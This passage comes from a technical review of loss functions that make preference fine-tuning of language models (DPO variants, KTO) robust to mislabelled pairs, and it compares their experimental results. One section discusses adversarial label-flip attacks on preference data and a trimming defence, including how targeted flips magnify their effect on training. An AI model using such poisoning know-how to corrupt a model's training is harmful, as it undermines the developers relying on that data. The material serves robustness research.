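
### Weighting suspect pairs

None of these losses gives a flipped pair less weight than a correct one when the model contradicts its label. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduce Dr. DPO, which does. Its loss is

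L_DrDPO = −β′ log E[ σ(m)^(1/β′) ]

where E is the average over pairs and β′ is a positive setting. Each pair gets DPO's weight, σ(−m), multiplied by σ(m)^(1/β′) and divided by the average of that factor over all pairs. A smaller β′ discounts contradicted pairs more steeply, and a very large one gives back DPO.

At the default of β′ = 1, the product is σ(m)σ(−m), which is KTO's curve applied to pairs. The loss becomes −log E[σ(m)], so minimizing it maximizes the average of σ(m), which is the same as minimizing the average pairwise sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m). On a full dataset, Dr. DPO at its default therefore has the same optimum as this symmetric loss and the same tolerance of uniform flips, without needing a noise rate. With small batches, dividing by the batch average changes only how much each batch counts.

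Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with one correct and one flipped pair, whose values of log σ(m) are −0.1 and −1.0. With β′ = 0.1, the two weighting factors are about 2.0 and 0.0, so the flipped pair has almost no influence. With the default β′, they are 1.42 and 0.58. Multiplying these factors by DPO's own weights gives the flipped pair 2.7 times the influence of the correct one, compared with 6.6 times under plain DPO. Wu and colleagues recommend starting with the default but acknowledge that some tasks may require searching for a better β′.

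Dr. DPO derives its loss from distributionally robust optimization, which normally means training against the worst plausible version of the data. Its formula, however, selects the reweighting under which the model's predictions look best. This is optimistic, because it treats the pairs that the model contradicts as the wrong ones. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) does use the worst case, but only for the preference probabilities. If the model favours A, the worst case is that fewer people prefer A than the data suggest. The paper shows that training against this possibility is equivalent to adding a penalty to DPO for overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. The method is therefore conceptually closer to cDPO than to Dr. DPO.

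### Estimating each pair's flip probability

Xu and colleagues use their model of instance-dependent noise to build FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO). If ε_x is the flip probability of a particular pair, the loss is

L_FA-DPO = −log [ (1 − ε_x) σ(m) + ε_x σ(−m) ]

The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the label after a possible flip. cDPO averages the logarithms of the same two terms, whereas FA-DPO takes the logarithm of their average. If the flip probabilities are right and below one half, FA-DPO's optimum recovers the true preference, as rDPO's does, but the loss cannot fall below zero. FA-DPO also gives less weight to a pair whose label strongly contradicts the model, because for any ε_x between 0 and 0.5 the gradient approaches zero as the margin becomes very negative.

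Xu and colleagues estimate ε_x from the length, perplexity and implicit reward of the two responses. They use only the average of each quantity and the absolute difference between the responses, so swapping the responses doesn't change the estimate. The flip model can therefore learn that annotators often mislabel long pairs, for example, but not which of two long pairs has the wrong label. Evidence about an individual label has to come from the language model's margin.

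If 60% of labels favor one response, the true preference could be 60% with no flips, unanimous with 40% flips, or unanimous for the other response with 60% flips. The labels alone cannot distinguish these cases, so FA-DPO depends on its features and its starting point. Xu and colleagues begin with a warm-up that fits the flip model using what the language model has learned early in training, then alternate between updating the two models.

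A bad start could harm training. At ε_x = 0.5 the pair has no weight, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so FA-DPO trains the model to prefer the rejected response, which is a mistake unless the label really was flipped. Developers do not have to supply a noise rate, but they have to choose the flip model's features and the warm-up. The flip model will miss any cause of errors unrelated to those features, and it may treat sincere disagreement as noise.

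### Filtering out suspect pairs

ROPO, from Liang and colleagues, alternates between training the model and ranking all pairs by their loss, and it discards the share ρ with the highest losses. Liang and colleagues prove that if the total weight must equal a fixed number of pairs, the best solution gives each pair a weight of 0 or 1, which justifies discarding pairs instead of reducing their weight.

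Since DPO's loss separates flipped from correct labels poorly, ROPO ranks pairs with a different one:

L_ROPO = 4α/(1 + α)² × [ −log σ(m) + α(1 − σ(m)) ]

This is DPO plus α times the pairwise sigmoid loss. The factor in front keeps the largest gradient weight at 1, and Liang and colleagues use α = 14 in their main experiments. The table compares the gradient weights of ROPO's loss, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1, and FA-DPO with an estimated flip probability of 0.1. The values are an original calculation, again expressed as multiples of the weight at a margin of 0.

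| Loss | m = −4 | m = 0 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.96 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| FA-DPO | 0.31 | 1 | 0.04 |
| ROPO, before filtering | 0.31 | 1 | 0.07 |

Like KTO, all three methods discount contradicted pairs, but they use paired data. As the margin becomes more negative, FA-DPO's weight keeps falling towards zero, while ROPO's levels off at about a quarter of its initial value because of the DPO term.

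Liang and colleagues recommend ρ = 20%, partly because they expect 20–30% of labels in typical preference data to be wrong. They acknowledge that removing a fixed share may discard too many pairs or too few. On a perfectly labelled dataset, this setting would discard a fifth of the correct pairs. If 40% of the labels were wrong, even perfect filtering would leave 20 wrong labels among every 80 remaining pairs, an error rate of 25%.

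Filtering can also remove important prompts. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because its responses are mislabeled. To keep such prompts, ROPO has the model write several new responses to each discarded prompt. It pairs each new response with each of the two original ones, labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. The label will be wrong whenever the new response is better than the original.

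*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* proves that any filter needs margins of order log n to find every flipped comparison among n pairs with one label each. A rough calculation shows why. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a sincere annotator picks the response with the lower reward with probability about e^−M when the reward gap M is large. Among n such pairs, about n × e^−M sincere labels will look just like flips, and this number falls below one only when M exceeds log n. For 60,000 pairs, the gap has to be at least 11, which means that people would prefer the better response about 99.998% of the time, and few real comparisons are that one-sided.

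The same paper proposes RW-DPO, which learns a reliability weight between 0 and 1 for each pair. A weight of 1 treats the label as correct, and a weight of 0 treats it as reversed. A penalty discourages low weights. In a simplified linear model, the paper proves that RW-DPO recovers both the preferences and the flips above this margin scale, provided the initial fit already points in the right direction.

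### Relabelling pairs and recognizing ties

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further than discounting or discarding a suspect pair. Their method sorts each pair into a mixture of three states and combines a loss for each:

| State | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | −log σ(m) | Trains on the label |
| Flip | −log σ(−m) | Trains on the reverse of the label |
| Tie | log(1 + e^\|m\|) | Pulls the margin towards 0 |

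The method sorts pairs by a standardized margin z, which is the pair's margin minus a running average over recent batches, divided by a running standard deviation. A high z counts as evidence for the clean state and a low z as evidence for the flip state, while a z near 0 gives little evidence for either. The method turns these scores into three weights that add up to 1. It uses plain DPO during a warm-up, then phases in the correction, mainly on pairs where one state clearly dominates.

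Because z is relative to the average, it can be low even when the model ranks a pair as the label does. Suppose the average margin is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and a pair has a margin of 0.5. The margin is positive, so the model's ranking matches the label, but z is −1.5. If the three states have equal starting scores and the other scaling settings are 1, the flip state gets a weight of 0.91. At full correction strength, training would then lower the margin with a weight of 0.45, whereas DPO would raise it with a weight of 0.38. These settings are illustrative, and a higher starting score for the clean state would make such reversals rarer.

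Reversing a label also makes another reversal more likely, because training on the opposite label lowers z further. KTO may ignore a correct label that contradicts the model's mistake, but PLC-DPO can reverse that label and reinforce the mistake. The warm-up and gradual correction reduce this risk but don't remove it.

The tie state is useful because neither order is right for two equally good responses. But its evidence score is highest at z = 0, where it equals the scores of the other two states, so the tie state can dominate only if its starting score is higher. Developers therefore have to decide in advance how readily the method should recognize ties. They also have to set how sharply z separates the states, how strong the correction can become and how confident the sorting must be.

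### Trimming without identifying flips

Every method so far that singles out suspect pairs depends on the model's current predictions. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) avoids this. Yang, Xu and Lai consider an attacker who flips up to K labels, chosen to do the most damage, and ask which pairs would be most harmful if flipped.

For a log-linear model, the effect of a label flip on the gradient can be computed before training. Let v be the difference between the feature vectors of the chosen and rejected responses. The gradient is −βσ(−m)v for the original label and βσ(m)v for the flipped label. Since σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, a flip always changes the gradient by βv, regardless of the model's parameters. The size of this change, β‖v‖, is the same for both versions of the label, so an attacker cannot hide a pair with a large effect by flipping its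 label.

Trim-K removes the K pairs with the largest scores and runs DPO on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs but gives high-scoring ones less weight. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far any attack with at most K flips can move the average gradient from that of DPO on the full clean dataset. For Trim-K, the limit has two parts. The first accounts for the information lost by trimming. The second accounts for flips that survive trimming and equals K/(N − K) times the largest remaining score, where N is the total number of pairs. With N = 10,000 and K = 500, the second part is about 5% of that score.

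Trimming removes the pairs whose responses differ most in the model's features, and these may be among the most informative. Removing them can be worthwhile against an attacker who targets such pairs, but it makes little sense when flips are uniform. If 500 of 10,000 labels have flipped at random, about 475 of the 500 that Trim-K removes will be correct. The developer also has to supply an upper limit on the number of flips. In models that are not log-linear, a flip's effect is not fixed in advance, and Yang and colleagues offer only preliminary experiments on small nonlinear models.

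## Label-flipping experiments on pairwise losses

Theory does not establish how much a symmetric loss or a noise correction helps in real fine-tuning, where data are limited and training is short. Researchers usually test this by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs, often 20% or 40%. They then train a model with each loss and compare the results with those from the unaltered data. The test pairs keep their original labels.

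### Two ways to score a model

Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the trained model gives the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one. It takes little compute to measure, but it only shows how the model ranks text it did not generate. Errors in the test labels also shrink the measured differences between methods.

To measure a win rate, researchers have the model write responses, and a judge, usually another AI model, compares them with those of a fixed opponent. The win rate is closer to what users care about, but the judge may favour long or confident answers. The figure also depends on the opponent, so win rates from different papers are not comparable.

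A loss that predicts preferences more accurately can still produce worse text. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* trained a small Google model, PaLM 2-XS, on plans for everyday activities, using unflipped labels that record how strongly an AI judge preferred one plan. On average, cDPO predicted the judge's preferences better than DPO, whose accuracy fell from 94.0% on pairs like those in training to 61.6% on pairs that included plans by GPT-4. But when the trained models wrote plans, DPO's beat GPT-4's in 66.2% of comparisons, while cDPO's did so in 35.7%. The paper attributes this to cDPO fitting the label probabilities closely, while text generation picks the likeliest response, which can be a poor one if poor responses are common in the data.

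Xu and colleagues found that after flipping labels, ranking accuracy could be either lower or higher than win rate. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, a 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO ranked only 51.9% of test pairs correctly, barely better than guessing, yet it beat the starting model in 64.4% of comparisons. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's HH data with a wider gap between chosen and rejected responses, flipping 10% of labels left DPO's accuracy at 93.5% but cut its win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%.

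### Changing only the loss

Nishimori and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison because they changed only the loss. They drew 20,000 training pairs each from HH and UltraFeedback and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to imitate the chosen responses. They then trained it with each loss for one pass over the pairs, keeping β at 0.1 and the learning rate the same. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers to 1,024 test prompts were more helpful than reference answers. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate and used ROPO's loss without its filtering.

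| Win rate (%) | HH, 0% flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, 0% flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| cDPO | 84.3 | 80.8 | 79.7 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 54.4 |
| rDPO | 84.4 | 81.6 | 79.7 | 60.4 | 58.1 | 55.2 |
| ROPO loss | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
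| Pairwise sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

As the share of flipped labels rose from 0% to 40%, DPO lost 4.9 points on HH and 4.8 on UltraFeedback, while the pairwise sigmoid held up better, losing 3.7 and 2.6. More than half of the sigmoid's final lead on each dataset was already present on the unaltered data, where it led by 1.3 and 3.0 points. This initial lead could mean that the original labels contain errors, or that the sigmoid suits these data for another reason, such as giving less weight to hard pairs.

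cDPO and rDPO did no better than DPO. With no flips, both losses are identical to DPO's, and the three scores differ by at most 0.2 points, so repeated sampling seems to move these averages very little. The rDPO result needs some caution, because the paper's appendix prints that loss with the wrong sign on its second term, so that it adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it. Code with the same slip would have trained a rescaled version of cDPO. It may only be a misprint, since the appendix also swaps cDPO's two weights. Code with that error would have trained on fully reversed labels at 0% flips, which is hard to square with a win rate of 84.3%.

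Symmetry alone does not explain the ranking either. The ramp loss is as symmetric as the sigmoid loss, but it matched DPO on HH with 40% of labels flipped. This may be because the ramp is flat beyond a margin of 1 in either direction, so pairs past that point contribute no gradient.

Each figure averages ten sets of responses from one trained model, so it does not measure how much results vary between training runs. All ten sets also used the same 1,024 test prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, although comparing methods on the same prompts cancels part of this error. The final lead of 5.2 points on UltraFeedback is therefore more convincing than the lead of 2.5 points on HH.

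The learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ may have favoured the symmetric losses. It was ten times the DPO default that Ethayarajh and colleagues cite for models of about 8 billion parameters. A high rate makes margins grow faster, and DPO loses its tolerance of flipped labels as margins grow. Nishimori and colleagues did not tune the rate separately for each loss, so a lower rate might have narrowed the gap.

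### An easier test with handwritten digits

The same paper includes a test with known rewards. Each training example is a pair of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset, and an image's true reward is the digit it shows. Nishimori and colleagues drew labels for 10,000 pairs from the Bradley-Terry model, flipped some of them, and trained a small image network for 100 passes. The first row of the table is an original calculation of the percentage of training labels that favour the larger digit. It is below 100% even without flips because, under Bradley-Terry, a 3 beats a 2 only 73% of the time.

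| | 0% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct training labels (%) | 91 | 83 | 75 | 67 | 58 |
| Accuracy, logistic loss (%) | 89.8 | 80.8 | 73.9 | 66.2 | 58.3 |
| Accuracy, unhinged (%) | 77.7 | 76.9 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| Accuracy, ramp (%) | 92.2 | 89.9 | 86.8 | 82.2 | 70.8 |
| Accuracy, pairwise sigmoid (%) | 91.2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 80.9 | 68.8 |

The logistic loss, which DPO uses, ends up with nearly the same accuracy as its training labels at every flip rate, as one might expect if the network has memorized its labels, including the wrong ones. The sigmoid and ramp losses avoid most of this drop in accuracy and beat the logistic loss by 10 to 16 points at flip rates of 20% and above. The gaps in the previous experiment may have been much smaller because language models are usually trained on each pair only one to three times. The unhinged loss loses little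 accuracy at flip rates up to 20%, but it is a poor choice because it is far less accurate than the other losses even without flipped labels.

### Where rDPO clearly wins

Chowdhury and colleagues obtained a much better result for rDPO. They gave GPT2-large the first 20 tokens of IMDb film reviews and generated four continuations of each. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and the higher-scoring one in each pair was labeled as preferred. After dropping pairs with nearly equal scores, they trained on 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. They then used the same classifier to score new reviews from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

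| Training steps | DPO, clean data | DPO | cDPO | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.99 |

rDPO matched DPO on clean data at every checkpoint. DPO's final score of 0.88 has a standard deviation of 0.32, which is about what would result if 12% of the reviews came out negative and the rest positive.

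rDPO was given the true noise rate both here and in Nishimori and colleagues' experiment, so knowing the rate cannot explain why it won only here. A more likely explanation is that the film task needs far less data. In theory, label flips multiply the number of pairs needed by 1/(1 − 2ε)², so with 40% flips, 10,000 pairs are worth about 400 clean pairs and 20,000 are worth about 800. Four hundred may be plenty for learning to write positive reviews, since every pair reflects the same preference, but 800 is not many for learning to be helpful across all kinds of requests. On average, rDPO's correction should recover the loss on the unflipped data, but with so little effective data, random variation can outweigh the correction.

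The film test also has unusually clean labels, and the same classifier that produced them computes the final score, an exact measure that doesn't exist for helpfulness.

Chowdhury and colleagues also report a gain on HH, but they don't mention flipping any labels for that test. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. They tried four noise rates for rDPO, found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for cDPO. The result is consistent with HH already containing some label noise, but rDPO also had a noise rate to tune, which DPO lacks.

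### Why the rankings change between papers

The next table compares the main tests. In each cell, the first number is for unaltered data and the second is for the highest flip rate, which is 30% in the PLC-DPO test and 40% in the others. Flips are uniform except in the FA-DPO test.

| Test | Model | Measure | DPO | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SymPO, HH | Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate | 84.5 → 79.6 | Pairwise sigmoid 85.8 → 82.1 |
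| SymPO, UltraFeedback | Llama-3.2-3B | Win rate | 60.3 → 55.5 | Pairwise sigmoid 63.3 → 60.7 |
| rDPO, film reviews | GPT2-large | Sentiment score | 0.99 → 0.88 | rDPO 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Dr. DPO, HH | Pythia-2.8B | Accuracy | 63.6 → 55.2 | Dr. DPO 66.2 → 58.8 |
| ROPO, UltraFeedback | Mistral-7B | Win rate | 90.6 → 82.7 | ROPO 91.1 → 87.7 |
| ROPO, TL;DR | Llama-2-7B | Win rate | 56.8 → 35.2 | ROPO 78.8 → 79.2 |
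| FA-DPO, UltraFeedback | Pythia-1B | Accuracy | 68.2 → 51.9 | FA-DPO 73.1 → 70.8 |
| PLC-DPO, Vicuna questions | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Win rate against clean DPO | Not reported with flips | PLC-DPO 66.9 → 61.9 |

In the Dr. DPO test, DPO's accuracy fell by 8.4 points and Dr. DPO's by 7.4, so most of Dr. DPO's final lead of 3.6 points again existed before any labels were flipped. The gap in win rate grew more, with DPO falling from 54.4% to 49.0% and Dr. DPO rising from 56.7% to 61.7%. Wrong labels should not improve a model, so part of that rise is probably variation between runs. rDPO did beat DPO at 40% flips in this test, by 1.9 points in accuracy and 4.5 in win rate.

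cDPO's results vary most. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiment it was never more than 1.6 points from DPO. Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback and found it far behind, at 58.9% compared with DPO's 82.7% at 40% flips. On HH_Golden with 20% flips, however, Xu and colleagues recorded a win rate of 62.3% for cDPO and 30.0% for DPO.

Training settings probably account for some of this. In Liang and colleagues' test, cDPO was already 14 points behind DPO before any flips were added. The two losses are identical at an assumed noise rate of zero, so either the assumed rate was higher or the training differed in some other way. The DPO score of 90.6% on unaltered data comes from Zephyr-7B-β, which another group had already trained and released, so DPO's apparent fall to 82.7% reflects both the flips and a different training run.

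Changing the base model alone can reverse which loss is more robust to flipped labels. Liang and colleagues also used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts. With Llama-2-7B, IPO fell from 54.2% to 51.6% as the share of flipped labels rose to 40%, while DPO fell to 35.2%. With Mistral-7B on the same data, IPO fell to 45.2% and DPO did better, at 49.6%.

Results from Cho and colleagues illustrate how much the dataset matters. They compared several methods with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using one fixed recipe for each method. ROPO's win rate against DPO averaged 59.6% on UltraFeedback alone, but 46.7% across all 57 combinations, with a low of 12.7%. rDPO's win rate was at most 50.2% on UltraFeedback but averaged 55.5% overall, second only to the 60.5% of their own method, PLC-DPO.

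### How much comes from the loss, and how much from filtering?

ROPO's large leads in the table come from a procedure that changes the loss, discards suspect pairs and adds new responses. Liang and colleagues tested these parts separately with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

| Win rate (%) | 0% flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| ROPO loss only | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
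| Loss and filtering | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Loss, filtering and new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

When 40% of labels are flipped, the loss alone accounts for 3.7 points of ROPO's 5.0-point lead over DPO. Filtering adds 1.7 points and the new responses subtract 0.4. The loss therefore contributes about twice as much as filtering at this flip rate, the highest tested, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective component. Without added flips, the loss alone scores slightly below DPO, but that comparison again involves the Zephyr model.

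On TL;DR with Mistral-7B, ROPO leads DPO by 16 points with no labels flipped. Liang and colleagues take this as a sign of heavy noise in the original data. The evidence is weak, because ROPO also trains on new responses that DPO does not use.

In the same experiments, longer training hurt DPO and helped ROPO. With 20% flips on TL;DR, Mistral-7B trained with DPO won 56.8% of comparisons after one pass over the data and 48.6% after three, while with ROPO it rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. Llama-2-7B fell from 42.4% to 39.2% with DPO and rose from 58.4% to 78.0% with ROPO. This agrees with the theory that DPO's tolerance of flips fades as training goes on, and it suggests that stopping early is an easy defence for anyone who stays with DPO.

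### Flips that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues designed a harder test using a random logistic model that computes a flip probability from features such as response length and perplexity. They reversed every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8, and adjusted the model so that this affected 10% to 40% of the pairs. FA-DPO then estimated the flips using only the length features.

With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO reached 98.8% accuracy on HH_Golden, compared with 58.6% for DPO, 62.0% for ROPO and 56.8% for rDPO. The gap persisted in larger models. With Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback at the same flip rate, FA-DPO reached 78.9% accuracy and a 68.5% win rate, compared with 65.0% and 56.1% for DPO.

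These flips act more like a consistent preference for the worse response in certain kinds of pairs than like random errors. Every pair above the threshold has a reversed label, so the flip rate there is 100%, far above the 50% limit for a symmetric loss. A model that learned the corrupted labels perfectly would get about 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the clean test pairs right at the four overall flip rates. On HH_Golden, DPO scored 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. It seems to have learned the reversed labels as well as the correct ones, and cDPO and ROPO scored within about four points of DPO at each rate.

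FA-DPO succeeds because its flip model has the right form for this noise, though it uses fewer features than the simulation did. Real annotators' mistakes may not follow a logistic function of length. The method also depends on its warm-up. With 20% flips on HH_Golden, accuracy was between 96.8% and 98.6% with the warm-up. Without it, accuracy was between 77.0% and 85.0%, no real improvement on DPO's 83.5%. On UltraFeedback without added flips, FA-DPO improved accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1% but barely changed the win rate (66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO).

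### Ambiguous pairs

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO with flips and ties. For the flips, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on altered data and used a separate reward model to judge its answers against those of a DPO model trained on the original data. Both models answered the 80 questions in the Vicuna test set.

| Win rate against clean DPO (%) | 5% flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
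| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

ROPO and PLC-DPO clearly beat rDPO and Dr. DPO at the higher flip rates. The order of the top two is less certain, because their gap at 30% flips is four of the 80 questions, and the standard error is more than five points. Both also score higher at 20% flips than at 5%, probably by chance.

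Judging by its own estimates, PLC-DPO seems to do more than undo flips. In a related test with Qwen2.5-7B, it gave the "flip" state 27% of the total weight when only 5% of labels had been deliberately reversed, and 47% when 30% had. Some of the extra weight may fall on errors in the original data, but it probably also falls on many correct labels. With 20% of labels flipped, the final weights ranked a randomly chosen flipped pair as more suspect than a randomly chosen unflipped one about 73% of the time, which makes them useful but far from reliable for detecting flips.

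For the tie test, Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose two responses had equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. At 30% ties, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons with DPO, while RE-PO, another method that reweights the original and reversed labels, won 51.6%. Because DPO was trained on the same altered data, these figures cannot show whether PLC-DPO's performance stayed the same or declined more slowly than DPO's.

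PLC-DPO also gives the tie state slightly more weight when human annotators disagree. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human labels per pair, the tie state's average weight was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most of them called a tie.

### What artificial flips leave out

The original labels in these experiments already contain errors. If a share η of them is wrong at random, flipping a further share ε at random brings the total share of wrong labels to η + ε − 2ηε. With 20% wrong at the start, a "20% flip" dataset has 32% wrong labels and a "40% flip" dataset has 44%. A researcher who gives rDPO the exact rate of added flips therefore still understates the total noise. Starting with cleaner pairs reduces this problem, and Xu and colleagues removed UltraFeedback pairs with small score differences before adding flips, as Chowdhury and colleagues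 did with the film reviews. But this filtering also removes the close comparisons on which people are thought to make most of their mistakes.

Uniform flips put many wrong labels on easy pairs, which is where losses work best if they give less weight to labels that contradict the model's predictions. If real errors are concentrated on pairs whose answers are similar in quality, those losses should help less than these experiments suggest. Uniform flips also lack the kind of pattern a model can learn from a shared bias, such as a preference for long answers.

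Deliberate attacks are another gap in the evidence. An attacker with a limited number of flips would choose the pairs that affect training most. Suppose each flipped pair affects the gradient three times as much as an average pair and in the same direction as the rest. Reversing 5% of the dataset would then shift the first update as much as reversing 15% at random. Yang, Xu and Lai designed Trim-K for such attacks, but its guarantee covers only log-linear models, and it is unknown how well it would protect a full-sized language model.

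Experiments with flip rates above 50% no longer measure tolerance of noise. At 50% the labels contain no information about which response is better, and at 100% they perfectly describe the opposite preference. A model that becomes less helpful after training on fully reversed pairs has learned the preference in its labels, and a method that kept the model helpful would have to ignore or reverse those labels.

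## Experiments that include KTO and other unpaired losses

The label-flipping experiments described so far compare only pairwise losses. KTO's reputation for tolerating bad labels comes from work by Ethayarajh and colleagues, who did not flip labels in any of their experiments. They trained models with KTO and DPO on public datasets, found that KTO usually matched or beat DPO, and inferred that the datasets are noisy enough for KTO's tolerance to help.

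### What the KTO experiments measured

Their largest comparison covers seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of HH and two other human preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers from the data. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO and DPO performed about equally well at every model size. Without it, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models (significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters), but there was no significant difference between the two methods on the four Pythia models.

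Label noise is an unlikely explanation for the Llama result. Without fine-tuning, the DPO models tended to ramble and invent entire conversations, while the KTO models gave answers of about the usual length. Fine-tuning the models first largely closed the gap, even though the preference labels stayed the same.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tested two other ways of learning from good/bad labels. One gives every chosen response a reward of +1 and every rejected response a reward of −1, then trains with an offline version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This method did as well as DPO on every model except the largest. The other, conditional fine-tuning, adds a "good" or "bad" marker to each training response and later prompts the model for a good one. It did significantly worse than DPO on the two largest models. Training on unpaired labels can therefore match DPO, but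 only with a suitable loss.

The strongest result for KTO comes from human judges. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with KTO and with DPO on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written and ranked by volunteers. They then paid workers to choose between each model's answer and the dataset's own. In 214 comparisons per model, the KTO model won 72.9% and the DPO model 62.1%, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. Many people contributed to OpenAssistant and probably disagreed at times, so the result is consistent with the idea that KTO handles conflicting feedback well. However, the experiment did not vary the amount of conflict, so other explanations are also possible.

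### Changing the curve

Experiments on UltraFeedback give more evidence about where KTO's advantage comes from. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with KTO for one pass over the data, then repeated the training from the same starting model with one part of KTO changed at a time. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages, and the average covers these four benchmarks and two others.

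| | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one response per pair | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, z0 fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, logarithmic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
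| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

The logarithmic version replaces 1 − σ(s) with −log σ(s) for desirable responses and makes the matching change for undesirable ones. The result is nearly the BCO loss, with z0 in place of BCO's baseline δ. The change cuts KTO's average lead over DPO from 3.8 points to 0.3, and scores are within 2.5 points of DPO's on all six benchmarks. Removing one response from every pair, which halves the data and leaves no pairs, lowers scores by only 0.2 points on average.

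Arranged by data and curve, the averages are:

| | Logarithmic curve | Sigmoid curve |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 36.1 (DPO) | Not tested |
| Binary labels | 36.4 | 39.9 (KTO) |

Switching from pairs to binary labels made almost no difference with a logarithmic loss, but switching from a logarithmic to a sigmoid loss made a large difference with binary labels. The comparison did not include a pairwise sigmoid loss, which also beat DPO when Nishimori and colleagues tested it on other models. Together, these results are good evidence that KTO's lead on UltraFeedback comes from the shape of its loss.

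These results are much weaker evidence about noise. Changing KTO's weights does similar damage. With λ_U at 1, raising λ_D from 1 to 2 lowers the GSM8K score to 43.0, about as far as the logarithmic curve does, and lowering λ_D to 0.5 cuts the BIG-Bench Hard score to 30.5. Unequal weights make the loss asymmetric, but they also change how hard training pushes good responses up relative to bad ones, which would matter even if every label were correct. The linear version is as symmetric as the sigmoid and scores higher on AlpacaEval 2 than both logarithmic losses, but its reasoning score collapses.

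The ablation suggests that training probably moved many examples away from s = 0. If every s had stayed near 0, the sigmoid and logarithmic curves would both have given all examples equal weight, and the optimizer would have evened out most differences in overall scale. The two versions of KTO should then have produced nearly the same model. Instead, their GSM8K scores differed by 11 points, which is far too much to attribute to the choice of 1,319 test problems, although it could reflect variation between training runs if that variation is very large. It is unknown whether the examples that moved were mislabelled or merely difficult.

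Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that noise and intransitivity in UltraFeedback's AI-generated labels help explain KTO's win on that dataset. They measured neither, so the reasoning is close to circular. When Gao and colleagues trained on the same dataset, KTO scored below DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. By the same reasoning, these results would suggest that the labels are clean. The two studies differed in their models, settings and adjustment for response length, any of which could have changed the ranking.

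### The missing flip test

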